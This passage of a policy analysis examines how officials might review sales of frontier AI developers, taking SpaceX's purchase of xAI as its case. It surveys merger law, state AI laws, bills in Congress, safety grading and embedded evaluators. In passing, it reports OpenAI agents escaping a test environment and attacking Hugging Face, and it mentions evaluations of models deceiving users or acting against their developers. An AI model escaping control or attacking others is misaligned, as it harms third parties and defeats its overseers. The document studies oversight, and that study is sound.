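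Musk also had less reason to resist a high price than an ordinary buyer would, and less reason to resist a low price than an ordinary seller would. If someone owns 40% of the buyer and 50% of the seller, and the buyer overpays by $10 billion, that person loses $4 billion as a buyer and gains $5 billion as a seller. The buyer's other owners lose $6 billion, and the seller's other owners gain $5 billion. A mistake in the price therefore mainly moves money between the other investors.

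Later events didn't reveal what xAI was worth either. After a five-for-one share split, the merger price was equivalent to about $105 a share. In June, SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) set a maximum price of $162, but that price covered rockets, satellites and AI together. SpaceX's accounts couldn't settle the question, because a company that buys another under the same owner's control generally records its assets at their old book value rather than their current value. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter pointing out that xAI had lost staff and that Musk had spoken of a need to rebuild. The letter questioned why SpaceX's disclosures didn't discuss testing whether xAI's assets had lost value.

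Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, had a further interest in xAI through his investment firm, Valor. Valor leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three contracts worth about $20.2 billion in total, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy for reviewing deals with its directors and large shareholders only when it completed its public offering, months after buying xAI. These facts don't show that Gracias influenced the price SpaceX paid.

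Musk had combined his companies before. xAI bought the social network X for $33 billion in shares in March 2025, and Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI shortly before the SpaceX deal (Fortune, 2026). Tesla later held about 19 million SpaceX shares, worth almost exactly $2 billion at the merger price, so it presumably received them in exchange for its xAI stake.

### What existing law tests

Several bodies of law can apply when someone buys an American AI developer. OpenAI's restructuring also came under charity law, but xAI wasn't a charity.

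| Law | What officials or judges test | Does AI safety count? | Effect on the xAI deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Whether the deal may substantially reduce competition | Only indirectly | Little overlap between the companies, and probably no duty to notify |
| Foreign-investment review | Whether a foreign buyer or investor could threaten national security | Partly | An American buyer and an American seller |
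| Directors' duties | Whether directors acted loyally and carefully, and in some sales whether they sought the best price | Rarely, except at a public benefit corporation | Texas and Nevada law |
| State laws on frontier AI | Whether a developer publishes a safety framework and reports incidents | Yes | No approval needed for the sale |

Merger review generally requires companies to notify two federal agencies of any deal worth more than about $130 million, then wait 30 days before completing it. The agencies can go to court to stop a deal that would harm competition. Safety could matter in such a case if the merger would end competition between two developers to build safer models. This objection would not apply to a careless buyer with no existing AI business.

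The notification rules exempt most deals between companies in which the same person holds at least half the votes. That exemption probably covered the xAI sale, which would explain how it could take effect on the day Musk announced it. It wouldn't cover SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a coding-tool company with other owners. SpaceX agreed to pay $10 billion in fees if it cancelled that $60 billion purchase, according to Fortune (2026). A fee that large would make a buyer reluctant to cancel its purchase of an AI developer, even if it found a safety problem after signing.

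The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can review foreign takeovers of American companies and some smaller foreign investments in sensitive technology. It can open a review itself, attach conditions to a deal, or recommend that the president order investors to sell their shares. It could reasonably object that a foreign buyer might pass model weights to a foreign military. But it has no power over an American buyer whose poor security might let the same military steal the weights.

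SpaceX's other businesses face much stricter rules. The company needs the FCC's permission to transfer control of its radio licences, and it needs permits from the aviation regulator for its launches. The FCC would therefore have to review a sale of SpaceX because of its satellites, not because of Grok.

### When directors must take the highest bid

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon still governs many sales. Revlon's board had favoured one bidder over another. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale was inevitable, the directors became "auctioneers charged with getting the best price" for stockholders.

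The Revlon rule applies mainly when a company is sold for cash or when a single owner will end up in control. It doesn't require a formal auction, and directors can prefer a lower bid that is more certain to go through. But they can't choose a lower bid just because the higher bidder would be bad for the public. Suppose again that a careful buyer offers $85 billion for an AI developer and a careless one offers $95 billion. If both offers are in cash and equally certain, the board of an ordinary Delaware company has to favour the careless buyer.

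Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, have more freedom because Delaware's statute requires them to consider more than stockholders' interests. Most lawyers think this relaxes the Revlon rule, although the courts have hardly tested it. A board could then choose the $85 billion offer if it had good reasons and no personal stake in the result. It wouldn't have to, because the statute protects directors who balance the interests reasonably, whichever offer they choose. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety questions under the 2025 settlement.

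None of this applied to xAI. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a similar form, but gave up that status in 2024. Nevada law protects directors more than Delaware law does. SpaceX is a Texas company, and a 2025 Texas law lets large companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake of up to 3% of the shares before suing on the company's behalf. At the merger valuation, 3% of SpaceX was worth $37.5 billion.

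Even Delaware's strictest test would not have covered safety. When one person is on both sides of a deal, a Delaware court can examine whether the process and the price were fair to the other shareholders. Tesla's investors brought such a case over its 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar company that Musk chaired. The trial judge criticised Musk's involvement in the process but found that Tesla had paid a fair price, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in 2023, seven years after the purchase. The courts had no reason to consider how the purchase affected anyone outside the two companies.

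### What the state AI laws do at a sale

California regulates the safety of frontier AI through a law known as SB 53, and New York does so through its RAISE Act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with a similar Illinois law as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither California nor New York requires official approval for the sale of a developer.

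State laws on frontier AI bind a developer whoever owns it, but a sale can change which duties apply. California reserves its heaviest requirements for developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so a small developer can become subject to them by joining a large group. Under the version of New York's bill that the legislature passed in 2025, anyone who acquired all the rights to a frontier model would also take on its developer's duties. The duties would then survive a sale, but nobody would check beforehand whether the buyer could perform them.

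A new owner also has a lot of influence over what those duties mean in practice. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own safety framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A buyer that wanted less testing could therefore acquire a developer, weaken its framework and comply with the weaker version.

The penalties are small too. The state laws cap a developer's total liability for an incident at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The higher cap is about 0.001% of what SpaceX paid for xAI. IAPP contrasts these caps with a federal draft from June 2026 that would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

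### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A company can acquire most of an AI developer's capabilities without buying the developer. It pays to license the weights, code and training methods, then offers jobs to the researchers who know how to improve them. The developer passes some of the licence fee to its investors and continues operating with its remaining staff under the same board.

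In 2024, Microsoft paid Inflection, a chatbot developer, about $650 million, mostly for a licence, and hired most of its staff. Nvidia's deals with Groq and Poolside were similar.

American merger rules require companies to report purchases of shares and assets, and an exclusive licence can count as an asset. A non-exclusive licence usually doesn't, because the seller can still license the same technology to others. Job offers don't count either. Antitrust agencies can investigate a deal that combines a non-exclusive licence with job offers, but they may learn of it only after the staff have moved, and they can't easily order researchers back to their old employer.

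Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with its licence from Inflection, amounted to a merger that it could review. It then cleared the deal because it expected no serious harm to competition. A safety law could use a similarly broad definition to cover any deal that gives someone a copy of a frontier model's weights.

Covering the staff would be harder. If a review began whenever a company hired, say, a third of a developer's researchers within a year, the hiring company could stop just below that level. A stricter rule could trap people who simply wanted to leave, including those leaving because they thought their employer was careless. SpaceX, by contrast, bought all of xAI, but the purchase couldn't make its researchers stay.

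The developer's safety commitments usually stay with the developer too. If it had promised to let outsiders test its models, a company that licensed those models and hired the team wouldn't inherit the promise unless the licence included it. A testing rule for everyone who trains or releases a frontier model would close this gap, which a review of share purchases alone would leave open.

### Proposals in Congress and pressure from the White House

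By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Main control |
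|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions against others |

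In Hashim and colleagues' comparison, none of the bills provides for review of a developer's sale. The sponsors' account of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also leaves out transfers. It mainly covers safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model.

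The bills would still affect a new owner. Under the MONITOR Act, the owner would need approval for its next advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators already working inside the developer might notice if the new owner cut back on testing. In July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) summarized an earlier FRONTIER Act, under which a new under secretary of commerce would receive registrations and define which changes to a safety framework count as material. A regulator could use that definition to catch an owner that rewrote the framework after a purchase.

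Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Many sales could close in that time. News of the xAI deal first appeared about a week before it was complete.

Meanwhile the government has acted without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let it restore them on 1 July. OpenAI limited a release at the government's request the same month. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a licensing system in practice. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's AI task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

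Export controls apply to the technology, so they remain in force after a change of owner. They could also give officials influence over the sale itself, which no statute provides. A buyer that expects to need the government's goodwill for every release has good reason to ask officials whether they approve of the purchase. Unlike an FCC decision on a licence transfer, their answer would come without published reasons, and a disappointed buyer would have no decision to challenge in court.

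### Should officials review a buyer's safety?

People who want strong rules for every developer can argue that a review of sales is unnecessary. In September 2026 a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urged the Senate to let the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" and to require independent audits. Such rules would cover founders who never sell their companies. OpenAI had not changed owners when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Outside reviewers had already given xAI poor safety grades when SpaceX bought it, and a review of the sale would have come almost three years after Musk founded the company.

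Continuous supervision is also practical because there are so few companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Inspectors who visited each developer every month would learn more about an owner's conduct than officials could from its promises before a sale.

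But Khan also explains why the rules may not be strong enough for some time. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model might escape its developer's control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Under the federal plan Khan examines, which OpenAI proposed in June 2026, annual audits would test whether a developer had followed its own framework, and the government's evaluator couldn't block a release. Under rules like those, a developer's safety would still depend heavily on its owner's choices.

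A review before a sale would have two advantages over later enforcement. The buyer wants permission, so it has a reason to hand over information that an existing owner might resist giving. Officials could also stop a buyer with poor security before it received the model weights, because afterwards they might not be able to tell how many copies existed.

The review could be limited to checking whether the buyer can keep the weights secure and requiring the buyer to follow the developer's existing safety framework until the regulator has considered any changes. A sale between two companies with the same owner, like xAI's, could go through quickly under such a review. A merit review of the buyer's character and intentions would be slower and would depend on the same kind of promises that broadcasters made to the FCC.

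The hardest objection to even a narrow review is that the regulator could use it to favour owners who were useful to the administration, as critics accused the FCC of doing in the Paramount sale. Under all three bills the regulator would sit in the Commerce Department, which has already forced one developer to withdraw its models. Congress could reduce the danger of favouritism by limiting the grounds for refusal to security and continuity, setting a short deadline, and letting the buyer appeal to a court. Some careless buyers would then get through, and Congress would be relying on the general rules to restrain them afterwards.

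## Grading AI developers on safety: what a merit review could measure

An official reviewing the buyer of an AI developer would need criteria that predict how the buyer will behave. The FCC never checked whether its preference for owner-managers predicted behavior, and lost in *Bechtel* as a result. Nonprofits already grade AI developers on safety, and their experience gives some idea of whether an official review could do better.

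### Scoring what companies have written

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which explain how each company will identify and control catastrophic risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and divided them into four equally weighted groups.

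| Group | What a framework should contain | Median score | Score from combining the best answer to each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, and a way to find new ones | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company will accept, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
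| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 51% |

Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), and Cohere scored lowest (8%). The researchers deliberately set an ambitious standard for a young field, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless.

The researchers gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", and they found a lot of the weaker wording. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without specifying what they meant. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A reviewer relying on these documents would have the same problem, as would anyone trying to enforce OpenAI's promise of "robust" policies on conflicts of interest.

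The study grades companies on their documents, as its authors acknowledge, so a company can score well for a process that works badly. OpenAI got 90% for having a board safety committee with the power to reverse decisions, but its agents still escaped in July 2026. A company can also ignore its own framework. xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

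A company could score 51%, far above Anthropic, by copying the best existing answer to each criterion, without changing anything it does. Stelling and colleagues reasonably take the 51% as evidence that better commitments are feasible, but it also shows how much a company could gain just by rewriting its documents. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. The researchers suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

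SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The study discloses this, and nothing suggests favouritism. But working with an examiner gives a company a good idea of what the examiner wants.

### Letting experts judge

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent each company a survey. Seven experts in AI research and governance then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

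Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table compares the two sets of results for the five companies that Stelling and colleagues count as leading developers.

| Company | Framework study | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
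| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The graders agree about the top and bottom of this group but not about the middle. A third rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted explicit commitments, and Meta made more of these, while other graders also considered research and model cards. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Index used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence.

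The Index focuses more on conduct. Its experts considered which tests companies had run, how their models performed on safety benchmarks and how the companies responded to serious incidents. But the Index relies mostly on public evidence, and the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It can't assess how much a company invests in protecting its model weights, because companies rarely disclose that. This information would be among the most important in a narrow review of buyers.

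Some indicators have little to do with safe practice. For example, companies get credit for answering the survey and for endorsing a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Five companies answered the survey. For the first time, xAI did not, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing survey probably wasn't the main reason for the drop, because the experts had more serious complaints about xAI, including the reported use of Grok to make sexual images of children.

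Expert judgement is harder for a company to tailor its documents to than a list of 65 criteria, but it is also harder to challenge. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for every score, so a company can see where it lost points. The Index publishes its evidence, average grades and selected comments, but not who gave which grade. One of its seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring in court. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, and having criticised a company isn't a financial conflict, but OpenAI would surely object to her grading it in an official review.

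Small differences in these scores don't mean much. In the framework study, the governance scores for five companies differ by one to four percentage points between the tables and the discussion. In the Index, OpenAI missed a C+ by about 0.02 of a grade point, a gap that two or three experts could have closed by each raising one grade by one step. In a scoring auction, differences of this size could decide who got the company.

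### Pledges that companies weakened

Both sets of graders found that companies had weakened earlier commitments. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a level that should trigger precautions. Its next framework mentioned only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". In February 2025 xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it said only that it "may" do such things.

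In the best-known change, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic did this in February 2026, so its top score in the framework study was for a policy that it soon replaced.

Anthropic published a long explanation of its decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued more generally that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. In June 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms everyone could verify.

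The companies have a point, since a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company waits for the others, nobody stops, and the Index's experts fear a race to the bottom. An official reviewing a buyer can treat a promise the buyer can rewrite after the sale as weak evidence of what it will do, without settling this argument.

A buyer's history of keeping specific promises is probably better evidence, and outsiders can sometimes check it, as they could with Grok 4's missing model card. But a reviewer who only deducted points for broken promises would favour companies that never made any. Mistral, for example, had no safety framework to weaken. The reviewer would also have to give credit for making precise promises.

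### Have the grades predicted anything?

Neither the framework study nor the Index tests its scores against later incidents. One such incident, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, came soon after the Index's experts had received their evidence. They had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, so their grade was no warning of the attack. Their comments were more useful. They criticised OpenAI for finishing outside tests of a model only after many employees had been using it, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use first. That advice might not have prevented the attack, which began in a test environment, but it did address dangers that arise before release.

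A proper test of the grades would need many more incidents. If two of five graded developers later had serious accidents, there would be a one-in-ten chance that those two had the lowest grades even if the grades were meaningless. The count of incidents also depends on who looks for and reports them. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only some of its own, and other developers' records might look better just because they searched less thoroughly.

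### What auditors would be able to see

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that independent experts verify developers' safety claims using confidential information, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models.

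The proposal describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends for the most advanced developers in the near term, auditors get more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet, so a dishonest buyer could still fool the best available audit.

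Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, which makes it harder for a company to prepare for the test. Audit findings would lapse once the assumptions behind them stopped being true, as would presumably happen after a change of owner. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

The paper points out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential acquirers. A buyer inspects an AI developer before paying for it, so a regulator could reasonably ask the buyer to accept an inspection too.

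Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The field is also small. Two SaferAI researchers contributed to both the paper and the framework study, and another of the paper's contributors, Robert Trager, was one of the Index's seven experts. An official who consulted all three sources would therefore get fewer independent opinions than it might seem.

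### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers have often examined only a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The two leading developers have now let some assessors work in their offices.

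Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this in September 2026. The next month, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Sam Altman had made a similar promise for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. It draws on Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

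| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Company's power over reports | No veto, but it can require some redactions | It can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Conversations with staff | | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

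OpenAI's programme is much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the programme. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the narrower access might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

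Anthropic's new terms are a real improvement. In the framework study, all twelve companies had scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference. METR arranged *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) before the new terms, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although Anthropic didn't remove anything.

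Redaction can still leave readers with little to check. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers go faster. The public therefore has to trust METR, though METR could say where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Secrecy could be less of a problem in a merit review, because an official reviewing a sale could be allowed to read the full version.

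Access to private information can reveal doubts that a company leaves out of its public statements. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of that report called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

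### Who the assessors depend on

Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place more evaluators at the company, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

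Gyges (2026) answers no to the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify a financial auditor, and that METR has too few staff. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have government authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

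The last objection is the most serious for a sale, because a new owner could end the assessors' access on its first day. A regulator could prevent this by making that access, and the assessors' right to publish, conditions of the purchase. Compliance would be easy to check, since the assessors would report a breach.

Voluntary access also limits the evidence to developers that take part. METR examined the risk that AI agents used inside companies might act against their developers' wishes. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. xAI, which SpaceX had just bought, did not take part.

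### A buyer with no record

All these methods work best on companies that already develop advanced AI. An investment fund or a phone company that wanted to buy a frontier developer would have no models to test, no incidents to count and no record of keeping or breaking safety promises. It could hire consultants to write an excellent safety framework, but the reviewer would have no conduct to compare it with.

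An audit of past conduct can screen out many more careless buyers than a test of documents. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 possible buyers would be careless owners. If the document test passes 90% of the careful buyers and 60% of the careless ones, 84 buyers pass, and 12 of them, or one in seven, are careless. If the audit also passes 90% of the careful buyers but only 20% of the careless ones, 76 pass, and four of them, or one in 19, are careless. A buyer without a record can take only the document test.

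Requiring a track record would solve this problem, but it would exclude almost everyone, since there are few frontier developers and merger law might stop them from buying one another. It would also shut out good newcomers like Hutchison's venture in Sweden, which eventually built its 3G network while the more experienced Orange gave up.

A reviewer could still learn something about a buyer new to AI. Auditors could test its computer security, which matters for protecting model weights and doesn't require experience with AI. The reviewer could also look at how the buyer had run other dangerous businesses, such as chemical plants, and whether the developer's senior safety staff intended to stay. Their plans would be informative because they know the work and have other job offers, although a buyer could pay them to stay quiet until the sale closed.

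The regulator could also let the buyer build a record before giving it full control. For the first year, for example, the weights could stay on systems that the buyer can't copy them from, the existing safety framework could remain in force, and embedded assessors could report on how the new owner behaved when a safety test delayed a release. A careless buyer might behave well for a year, as some broadcasters did for the FCC, but it would have to accept real delays, which is harder to fake than a document.
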